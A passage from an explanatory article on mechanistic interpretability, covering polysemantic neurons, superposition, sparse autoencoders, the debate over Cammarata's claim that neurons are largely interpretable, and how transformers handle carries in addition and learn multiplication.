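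The first neuron in this example is hard to interpret because no short label covers everything it responds to. Its value is 1 for a number ending in 6 and −0.5 for French text or an open bracket. When a number ending in 6 occurs in French text, its value is 0.5, which might be mistaken for a weaker version of the first signal. We could also rotate the three directions together by any angle, which would change both neurons' values but not the value read along each direction. In that case, what a neuron responds to would be an accident of training.

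The rotation leaves the network's output unchanged only because these two neurons have no thresholds. Neurons in an MLP layer do have thresholds, so there is some advantage to aligning features with individual neurons. Superposition explains how unreadable neurons could arise, but not how common they are in a real model.

### Later layers that make up for a loss

Entanglement can also mislead researchers who ablate parts of a network, because later layers may compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. When researchers remove the head, a later one that had contributed nothing now adds 1.5. The logit falls by only 0.5, so the first head looks a quarter as important as it was.

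When Wang and colleagues studied the circuit that completes "John bought flowers for" with "Mary", they removed the heads that normally copy the right name, and other heads began to copy it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this kind of self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, but it varied so much between prompts that it sometimes exceeded the removed head's original contribution. Part of the cause is that the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it computes the logits, so when one contribution disappears, the rescaling can enlarge all the others. This alone restored up to 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution.

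The ablations in arithmetic have the same weakness. When Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one rule from Llama3-8B, the model still solved most of the matching questions, perhaps because other rules support the same answers. But later layers may also have changed their behaviour in response, and we can't tell from accuracy alone how much each contributed. A better test is to compare how much the neurons add to the correct answer's logit in a normal run with how far that logit falls when they are removed.

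### Untangling one network with another

If a network has packed its features together, researchers might be able to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simple network that they train to do this. It turns the values x at some point in the model into a much longer list f, most of which should be zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(E · x + b)

x̂ = D · f

Training sets E, b and D to minimise

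|x − x̂|² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt values. The second penalises active features, and the constant λ sets how heavily. Ideally, each entry of f then stands for one thing that a person can name. Anthropic used this method in 2023 to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used to trace 36 + 59 is similar but imitates a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its values. Sparse autoencoders are still popular, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, lists collections of them for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

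Each entry of f is again a weighted sum with a threshold, so an autoencoder can't fully undo superposition when several features are active together. In the example with three features, a unit meant to detect A should output 1 whether A is active alone, with B, or with C, so adding B or C must not change its weighted sum. But A points exactly opposite to B and C combined, so if neither B nor C changes the sum, A can't change it either.

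How researchers judge the results is also a problem. In 2025, a team trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random, so the transformers had learned nothing and couldn't add 36 and 59. The common scores, which measure how well an autoencoder rebuilds the values and how well automatic descriptions fit its features, were broadly similar for random and trained transformers. In a January 2026 revision, the team wrote that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but that average scores are often not enough to tell whether an autoencoder has found them.

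One possible reason is that text already has the structure that an autoencoder detects, and a random network largely preserves it. Even an untrained model represents "36" and "37" differently, so an autoencoder could find a feature for "36" that fits its description perfectly. That feature would reflect the text rather than how a trained model adds. A good description therefore needs support from an intervention, which is why Ameisen and colleagues also changed their features and observed the effect on Haiku's answer.

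A second network also requires extra training and adds its own errors. These drawbacks are harder to accept because Arora and colleagues found that neurons can describe a computation about as sparsely as an autoencoder's features can. Researchers still disagreed widely on this at the start of 2026. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) regarded widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental problem for explaining neurons and proposed using a team of AI agents to describe each neuron's several meanings.

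### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata makes a bolder claim, that superposition was the wrong explanation. In a 2020 paper, he and Chris Olah, now head of interpretability at Anthropic, had presented the cat-and-car neuron as a mixture of unrelated things. When he looked at the images again, he noticed that they share a V shape, found in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

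The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its value the other way, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It also reports that a 30 October revision of the essay made the claim more modest. The neuron still detects cats and cars, and the V shape connects them.

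The V shape explains the responses better than the old label, which gave no reason to expect a response to a pool table or a weaker response to round things. But people are good at finding something in common between two pictures. To show that the connection is real, researchers would need a control like the one for sparse autoencoders. They could mix the images that activate two unrelated neurons, present them as images from a single neuron, and count how often reviewers still find a common theme. If reviewers often did, finding a theme for the real neurons would be only weak evidence of a real connection.

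The 2020 paper also contained a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah assumed the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the same form.

His other evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, but kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent were, by his estimate. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories. A single car neuron, for example, responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds. If superposition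 were the cause, we would expect the small networks to pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

### How a neuron could come to have several meanings

Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation as an alternative to superposition. In his account, a neuron starts with one meaning during training and then adds meanings related to those it already has. In a language model, he found a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated.

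Both explanations allow a neuron to respond to several things, but they differ on which things. Under superposition, a network can combine almost any features that rarely occur together, so the choice is largely arbitrary. Under recursive generalisation, each meaning should have some connection to an earlier one, and the meanings should appear in a sensible order across saved versions of the model. We could also retrain the network from different random weights. If the same things kept sharing a neuron, arbitrary packing would be a poor explanation.

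Cammarata doesn't rule out superposition. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes a list from the essay of possible causes of neurons that look polysemantic, which include superposition, poor tools, poor explanations, poor learning and recursive generalisation. In one frontier language model, Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, a neuron that fired for both "pr" and web addresses in an encoded format. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

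### Three figures that measure different things

The figures that made the essay famous concern language models:

| Year | Model | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A short description explains over half the variance in the neuron's values | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of a random sample of 500 |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | The neuron pole has one main job | About 90% |

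The 70 per cent figure comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, about another 7 per cent of poles have two related functions, and between 2 and 4 per cent are not yet understood.

The readable share of neurons was measured with different tests, so the jump from 1.7 to 70 or 90 per cent was not "apples-to-apples", as thezvi puts it. In the 2023 project, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron, and a model then used the description to predict the neuron's value at every word. A neuron with a single clear function could fail this test because GPT-4 described it badly, or because nobody could predict its exact values from one phrase. The higher figures come from the much easier test of whether a neuron has one main meaning.

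A sample of 500 neurons gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so another sample would probably also have given a figure close to 70 per cent. A stricter definition of "one main meaning" could change that figure much more.

The figure for Qwen also uses a different unit, the pole, which is one sign of a neuron's activation. The gated neurons in Qwen can have large activations of either sign, and a negative activation reverses the sign of the output vector the neuron writes. If a neuron has one job when positive and another when negative, the audit counts two poles with one job each. Activations in GPT-2 can hardly go below zero, so each neuron effectively has one pole. An audit of whole neurons would therefore penalize Qwen more than GPT-2.

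Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on choices about what to count, such as how many weak activations to include. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a reviewer could count as the same meaning or as several. The tools also make mistakes. This neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because the audit examined only the words that came before, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

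*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* explains why such choices matter by listing several meanings of "monosemantic", the opposite of polysemantic. The word can describe a unit that fires for a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or cannot be split further. A neuron can pass one test and fail another. The 2023 audit tested descriptions and the new ones come closest to testing whether the inputs are coherent, but for arithmetic the causal role matters most.

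### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture of the field. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay is too loose in defining a neuron with one meaning, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

Cammarata partly anticipates this complaint in the essay, saying that little in interpretability depends on what counts as one thing and that why things share a neuron matters more. That is a fair reply if the aim is to refute arbitrary packing, but it doesn't support the 90 per cent figure, which depends directly on what counts as one thing.

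Nanda also objects that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. More generally, a neuron's usual meaning doesn't tell us what it contributes in every combination. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. Even if only 2 to 4 per cent of the poles remain unexplained, that is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

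Others were harsher. According to a Newsroom America article on the debate (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, said researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent may not conflict, because a list of what most neurons respond to could explain only a tiny part of how a model works.

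### The companion paper

Goodfire published the technical evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues move some way towards Nanda's position. They treat a neuron's role in the computation as the main question and the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, then group its uses into what they call modes. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the others. But they concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

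They report three further results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.
- Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
- When predictions based on the descriptions replaced a neuron's strong activations, they undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing it, as a share of what could be undone.

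The second test is fairly easy to pass. If a neuron fires for mentions of Colorado, the vague description "places in America" would separate its passages from most random text. The third is harder because the predictions have to work inside the model. The 73 per cent result is good, and it applies to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues say have most of the influence on later parts of the network.

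The 2.9 per cent rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, so it can hide a complete failure at a rare task. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, that the model's average loss is 2, and that removing weak activations raises the loss on every sum by 5. The average then rises by only 0.0005, or 0.025 per cent, even though the model can no longer add.

On 28 November, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reported what happened when it applied the first of these tests to 23 open models. It held the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In the four families of ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still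 rose:

| Family | Model size (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Goodfire tested, also looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. Besides the experts chosen for each token, it has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If we count the shared expert, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed from 18 to 12 per cent.

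Neither study shows how many neurons a model needs to compute a sum. Nikankin and colleagues kept about 3,200 neurons in the second half of Llama3-8B, far fewer than any figure in the table, but they had to preserve only arithmetic, and they set the other neurons to their averages instead of zero. Still, a full explanation of what the largest Gemma 3 model does at one token would have to account for the combined effect of some 286,000 neurons, even if each neuron is clear on its own.

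The choice of test texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may do something else in such situations, and a random sample of text will contain few examples of them.

### One neuron that writes "John"

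A neuron can look polysemantic from its inputs and still do only one thing to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes such a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active in a question about a password-cracking program and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", first for John the Ripper and then for the evangelist. An earlier automatic description, based on when the neuron fires, doesn't mention the name.

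Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, looked at what neurons write to the residual stream in many such cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

This is better evidence against arbitrary packing than a list of similar inputs, because it concerns what the rest of the network receives. But it fits less well with the hope that understanding single neurons will be enough. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread across many neurons but still readable. A sum may be similar, with many readable neurons supporting the answer 95 and no single neuron whose removal changes it to 94.

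### From naming neurons to explaining a sum

Suppose that Cammarata is right and nearly every neuron has a clear label. We would still need to know what the network does with them. Take two neurons that each receive two inputs, a and b, both either 0 or 1:

first neuron = ReLU(a + b)

second neuron = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The first reports how many inputs are on, and the second fires only when both are. These labels are complete and correct, but the network can use the same neurons for three different calculations:

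| Output | a = 0, b = 0 | One input is 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second | 0 | 0 | 1 | Are both on? |
| first − second | 0 | 1 | 1 | Is at least one on? |
| first − 2 × second | 0 | 1 | 0 | Is exactly one on? |

The difference lies entirely in the output weights. We can read the weights of two neurons and work out which calculation they perform, but when thousands of neurons feed into one another through several layers, working this out is most of the work of explaining them. According to HeadTopics, Nanda similarly says that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect to form circuits.

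Arithmetic is an unusually good test of the step from labelling neurons to explaining a computation, because Nikankin and colleagues had already labelled 91 per cent of the important neurons in Llama3-8B two years before Cammarata's essay. The labels show which neurons a sum depends on, but not yet how those neurons produce the answer. In the small Pizza networks, too, a neuron's frequency and phase explain little about how the network adds until one sums the outputs of many neurons, as Yip and colleagues did.

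Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it progresses. In passages that thezvi quotes, he compares it to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, in which every piece of understanding limits what the remaining pieces can be. If we know what drives a neuron and what later neurons do with its output, few descriptions of it will fit both. He suggests that this narrowing might be most of what the field needs, but calls the idea highly speculative.

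The crossword analogy has some support in arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues could make sense of 28 neurons in Llama3.1-8B because they already knew which directions carry the result of a sum. But a crossword's grid shows which answers constrain each other, whereas researchers have to find out which neurons depend on which. Much of that dependence involves attention, which has no neurons of this kind and has to bring 36 and 59 together before any neuron can respond to both.

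Goodfire itself doesn't expect neurons to be enough. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, considers MLP layers fairly tractable already, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He expects researchers to study attention with a method that takes apart the weights, and the residual stream with yet another tool.

### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to read. OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, November 2025). During training, they forced most of the weights to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then gave the models simple tasks in Python code and removed everything a model didn't need for the task.

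In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron signals that a token is a quotation mark, and another signals which kind it is.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal from there to the end of the text.
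4. The output weights turn this signal into the matching mark.

These few connections could do the task alone, and the model failed without them. For this small task, the explanation covers all four levels, from the location of the computation down to individual weights.

In another task, a model decides how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens. An open bracket contributes less to this average in a long list, so this explanation predicts that the model will lose track of it. Gao and colleagues fooled the model this way. A successful prediction like this is better evidence for the explanation than a high faithfulness score, because the failure was not used to find the circuit.

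The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while Llama3-8B has 8 billion weights.

An explanation of a sparse model also applies only to that model. If OpenAI trained one to add and found that it carried digits, we couldn't conclude that Llama does too, since even networks trained on the same small task can learn different algorithms, such as Clock and Pizza. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones, so that a change in one has a matching effect in the other, but they describe these results as preliminary.

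### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition works on an existing model. It tries to split the weights, which are the same for every input, into parts that each do one job. Sparse autoencoders instead split up the values that pass through the network, which change with the input.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) describe one version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

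W ≈ W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + …

Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. For every input, a small extra network estimates how important each piece is, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, they multiply the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece stays as it is. If g is 0, the piece can shrink by any amount, and the output should still not change. Training rewards low values of g, so it looks for pieces of which each input needs only a few.

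The weights of the network with three features in two neurons split into three pieces, one each for A, B and C. If only A is active, the piece for B has nothing to store. When it reads the stored values, it produces a number between −0.5 and 0, depending on m, which the threshold turns into 0. So we can shrink the piece for B by any amount without changing the output. The weights therefore separate by feature, even though the two neurons are as polysemantic as before.

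Bushnaq and colleagues showed that their method recovers the right pieces in small networks of this kind, where the answer is known in advance. An earlier version, from January 2025, was sensitive to its settings and needed a great deal of compute because each piece was as large as the whole network. The newer method needs less compute, but it still has to learn the pieces and the estimates of their importance anew for each model. Researchers then have to work out which pieces in different layers belong to the same mechanism, and what that mechanism does.

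*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder way of splitting a language model's weights, ranking the parts by how sharply the average loss rises when they change. Parts that many inputs share tend to rank high, because changing them raises the loss on all those inputs. When the researchers removed the low-ranking parts, the model recited much less memorised text. Its logical reasoning survived, but its arithmetic and recall of facts became consistently worse.

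Some researchers suggest that arithmetic relies on specialised directions in the weights rather than general-purpose mechanisms. This could mean that models add with many memorised rules, or with a compact algorithm used for nothing else. Sums are rare in ordinary text, so either would rank low in importance on such text. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by removing the low-ranking parts a few at a time. Different sums should fail at different points if the model uses memorised rules, while damage to a shared algorithm should affect most sums at once.

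## Whether an explanation of one sum holds for others

Most experiments on how language models add use two numbers of up to three digits, a plus sign, and an answer that fits in one token. A model might use different components to add longer numbers or to solve the same sum in a word problem, even though a person who can add 36 and 59 can usually do both. Researchers therefore have to test an explanation of 36 + 59 separately on longer numbers and on word problems.

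### Writing the hundreds before the units

People add from the right, so they know each carry before they need it, but a language model writes its answer from the left. To add 147 and 255, it has to write the 4 of 402 first. The hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, so the answer starts with a 4 if the units produce a carry and a 3 if they don't. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the units carry a 1 into the tens, which makes them 10 and carries a 1 into the hundreds. In 147 + 252, the units add up to 9, so there is no carry and the answer is 399.

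Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models use only the next column to the right to predict a carry. When a model writes the hundreds digit of a sum, it adds no carry if the tens digits add up to 8 or less and adds one if they add up to 10 or more. If they add up to exactly 9, the model picks a carry without using the ones digits, which determine it.

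Researchers tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, which read and write numbers one digit at a time. They trained probes to read the digits of the answer from Mistral and the larger Gemma as the model wrote the first digit. The tens digit was fairly easy to read, but accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24 per cent in every layer, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

They also wrote 100 sums for each way in which a carry can or cannot reach the hundreds. The last two columns show the percentage of complete answers that were right:

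| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 99 | 100 |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77 | 94 |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71 | 80 |

The models fail on the sums where the proposed rule predicts failure, but less often than it predicts. A model that didn't use the units couldn't distinguish the last two kinds of sum, so its scores on them would add up to about 100, whatever answers it gave. Mistral's scores add up to 148 and Gemma's to 174, so both models must make some use of the units.

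The overall figures point the same way. Baeumel and colleagues calculate the rule's accuracy on the first digit from the 19 possible sums of two digits, 0 to 18, of which only one requires a guess:

(18 + 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

They treat this as an upper bound for the models. But the 19 possible totals aren't equally common. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so a model that guesses with even odds in those cases would be right about 95 per cent of the time. Gemma 2 9B got the first digit right in 98.8 per cent of sums, which is higher than both figures.

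Wen and colleagues proposed that Qwen3-4B makes a noisy estimate of the carry. That account would fit these results better than a strict limit of one column. In their terms, the carry potential for the hundreds in 147 + 255 is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. At the noise level they found in Qwen, a model would get this carry wrong 34 per cent of the time. For 149 + 259, where the units add up to 18, the carry potential is 1.08 and the error rate would be 5 per cent. Under the one-column rule, both error rates would be 50 per cent. Sorting the hard sums by the total of their units would show which account fits Mistral and Gemma.

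The one-column rule does better as a rough description of longer lists of numbers. With four numbers, the units column can produce a carry of up to 3, so the next carry is uncertain whenever the tens digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. This happens in three cases out of ten, compared with one in ten with two numbers. Baeumel and colleagues found that accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts as the lists grew longer, but fell further than predicted with eight or more numbers.

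### How tokens change the problem

Llama-3 can avoid this difficulty with 147 + 255, because it writes 402 as one token, and the probes could read all three digits. With six-digit numbers, it returns at the boundary between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the model has to write 223 before 016. The hundreds add up to 9, so a carry from the tens decides the last digit of the first token. Both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B became much less accurate at that digit in sums of this kind.

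Tokens may also explain why similar groups of neurons behave differently in two models. In Llama3-8B, the group for one digit position could change its own digit but did not pass on a carry. Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 9B as it writes the hundreds digit. In 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the tens group's values with those from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. Across 200 such swaps, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8.

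Gemma's tens group does pass on a carry. At that point Gemma doesn't immediately need the tens for anything else, whereas Llama has to produce the tens and the hundreds together. If this is why the group passes on a carry, the explanation of a digit group depends on how the model's designers chose to split numbers into tokens.

How the models represent numbers seems to depend much less on tokens. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found a separate circle for each decimal digit in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Moving a digit halfway round its circle, which adds 5 to it, often changed the number correctly. These circles differ slightly from those of the number helix. The numbers 30 and 39 are at the same point on the circle for the tens digit but 32° apart on the helix's circle of period 100.

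### Attention heads that bring in the carry

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, looked for the components that signal a carry within a model. They compared nearly identical sums, one with a carry and one without, such as 13,337 + 16,663 = 30,000 and 13,337 + 16,662 = 29,999. In the first, the units produce a carry that passes through three columns whose digits add to 9 and reaches the leading digit, four columns away.

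Researchers ran Mistral-7B on a sum without a carry and replaced one attention head's value, at the digit that decides whether there is a carry, with its value from a sum with a carry. When the carry came from the next column, replacing a single head's value could change the probability of the higher digit by up to 50 percentage points. The heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers, mainly 15 to 20. When the carry came from two columns away, no head changed the probability by more than about 2 points.

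The attention patterns suggest why. As the model writes each digit of the answer, these heads attend to the two digits in the next column to the right. For longer carries they would have to attend further ahead, but their attention spreads unevenly over the digits.

Wang and colleagues then stopped the two most important heads from attending to the digits that produce the carry. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

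| Condition | Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry from the next column | 99.2 | 91.2 | 99.3 |
| The same, top two heads blocked | 34.8 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| The same, random heads blocked | 97.0 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| Carry from four columns away | 30.0 | 48.2 | 80.6 |
| Similar four columns, no carry | 80.2 | 44.2 | 37.3 |

With the heads blocked, the models still added the column correctly but left out the carry. This is good evidence that the heads have the same role in all three models, at least for short carries. The last two rows cover long carries. Each model's two scores there add up to between 92 and 118, close to what we would expect if its answers didn't depend on whether a carry was coming. Mistral mostly answers as if there is no carry, and Gemma mostly answers as if there is one.

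The researchers also tried to repair Mistral without training it. When no carry was due, they blocked the heads' attention to the next column. When one was due, they increased the attention to the column where it started. Accuracy on sums of two 20-digit numbers rose from 2 to 38 per cent.

The researchers' procedure works out from the digits whether a carry is due and where it starts, so the model no longer has to do the part it is bad at. The result confirms that these heads control the carry, but it doesn't show that Mistral could find long carries with slightly better attention. Even with this help, Mistral got most 20-digit sums wrong, and its accuracy at 60 digits was close to zero. Wang and colleagues think the values that the heads move also lack the information about long carries, so attending to the right place cannot recover it.

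### Small networks that carry correctly

Transformers can learn to handle long carries exactly, but not all of them do. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez described a one-layer network that they had trained only on sums of two five-digit numbers. They predicted from its mechanism that it would struggle with rare carries that pass through several columns. As they predicted, it could add 45 and 55 but was unreliable on sums like 445 + 555.

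In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small networks, nearly all with two or more layers, on addition, subtraction or both. They altered 60 per cent of the training questions to include more of the rare hard cases. Twenty-nine of the networks made fewer than ten errors on a million test questions.

The researchers then worked out a procedure from these networks. It first gives each column one of three marks:

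- 0 if the digits add up to 8 or less, so the column cannot produce a carry
- 1 if they add up to 10 or more, so it must produce one
- U if they add up to 9, so it is still uncertain

It then combines the marks from left to right. If X is the mark so far and Y the mark of the next column to the right, then

combine(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

In 147 + 255, the tens get a U and the units a 1, which combine to 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 55,555 + 44,448, the marks are U, U, U, U and 1, which also combine to 1, so the answer, 100,003, has an extra column. This procedure resolves every U, whereas the one-column rule would stop at the first and produce a guess.

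An automatic search found components for every required step in all 27 accurate networks that could add. The steps were always in a workable order, but different heads carried them out in different networks. In one five-digit network, the researchers kept only the 48 of 152 components that they had mapped. The network retained 94 per cent of its accuracy when they set the other components to their average values, and 62 per cent when they used values from other questions instead. When they kept a random set of 48 components, the network retained none of its accuracy under either method.

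The map was less complete for subtraction. In a network that added and subtracted eight-digit numbers, the mapped components retained only 19 per cent of the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer. The researchers traced a similar failure in a six-digit network to about ten attention heads that bring in the borrow. The search had missed these heads because they do the same job, so removing any one of them has almost no effect. Restoring them brought the accuracy back to at least 94 per cent of normal. Searches that remove one component at a time could miss a similar group in a large model.

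These networks show that a transformer can carry correctly, so the failures in large models are more likely to come from training than from the architecture. When random numbers are added, three given columns all add up to 9 in only one of 1,000 sums, so learning a method for such cases would do little to improve a model's predictions of ordinary text. Quirke and colleagues don't claim that large models use their procedure, and the experiments on Mistral and Gemma suggest that these models do not.

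### Multiplication and the working that disappears

Even writing numbers from right to left isn't enough for a transformer to learn multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, with every number written units digit first. After standard training on questions and answers, a two-layer network and a 12-layer network each got less than 1 per cent of the products right.

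Each digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits. If a₀ and b₀ are the units of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens, and so on, then the value at place k is

vₖ = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ for all i + j = k) + carry from vₖ₋₁

The network writes the last digit of vₖ and carries the rest. For 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8. The tens give 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the network writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds give 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the product is 408. With two four-digit numbers, the middle digits depend on most of the 16 digit pairs. The network with standard training soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third lowest, but it never learned the four in between.

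Another two-layer network, with four heads per layer, reached 100 per cent accuracy after a different kind of training. At first, its training texts contained the working as well as the answer, in the form 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 (408) = 408. After each pass through the data, the texts contained a little less of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. By then, the network had to do the intermediate steps internally.

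Bai and colleagues traced where it does them. In the first layer, each head attends to one pair of digits and leaves information about that pair in the residual stream at the current token. When the network later writes a digit, second-layer heads collect the pairs it needs from those tokens. To write the hundreds digit, for example, the network needs these pairs:

| Token where the information is stored | Pairs stored there |
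|---|---|
| Units digit of the second number | a₂ and b₀ |
| Hundreds digit of the second number | a₁ and b₁, a₀ and b₂ |
| Units digit of the answer | a₁ and b₀, a₀ and b₁ |

The last two pairs supply most of the carry. The remaining pair, a₀ and b₀, matters little for this digit, and the network might compute it in more than one way.

The account is clearest about where the information goes. A first-layer head writes a weighted average of the codes for two digits. This average identifies the pair, but a later step still has to multiply the digits, for example to turn 3 and 4 into 12.

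Two further results support the account and suggest that the failed network lacked the intermediate value vₖ. A probe could read vₖ much more accurately from the successful network's second layer than from the failed network's. When Bai and colleagues added a training signal that rewarded a network for making vₖ readable in this way, the network learned to multiply without training examples that showed the working.

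The successful network also represents digits with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, as GPT-J does. When the digits are plotted along three main directions, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another, parallel to it. A tiny network trained only on products and a general-purpose model that adds therefore represent digits in much the same way, although they use that representation differently.

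When a large model writes out its reasoning, some of the working that would otherwise disappear stays in the text. If it writes "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1" before it answers 147 + 255, later passes can read the carry, and no single pass has to look several columns ahead. Readers can also see an intermediate result that would otherwise exist only as values in the network.

Even when a model writes out its working, it still needs a pass through all its layers to get from 7 + 5 to 12, and the text doesn't explain that pass. The text breaks one hard question about the network into several easier questions of the same kind. The model also may not rely on every step it writes. The training that Bai and colleagues used turned written working that anyone could read into attention patterns that took a research project to find.

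### The same calculation in symbols, words and code

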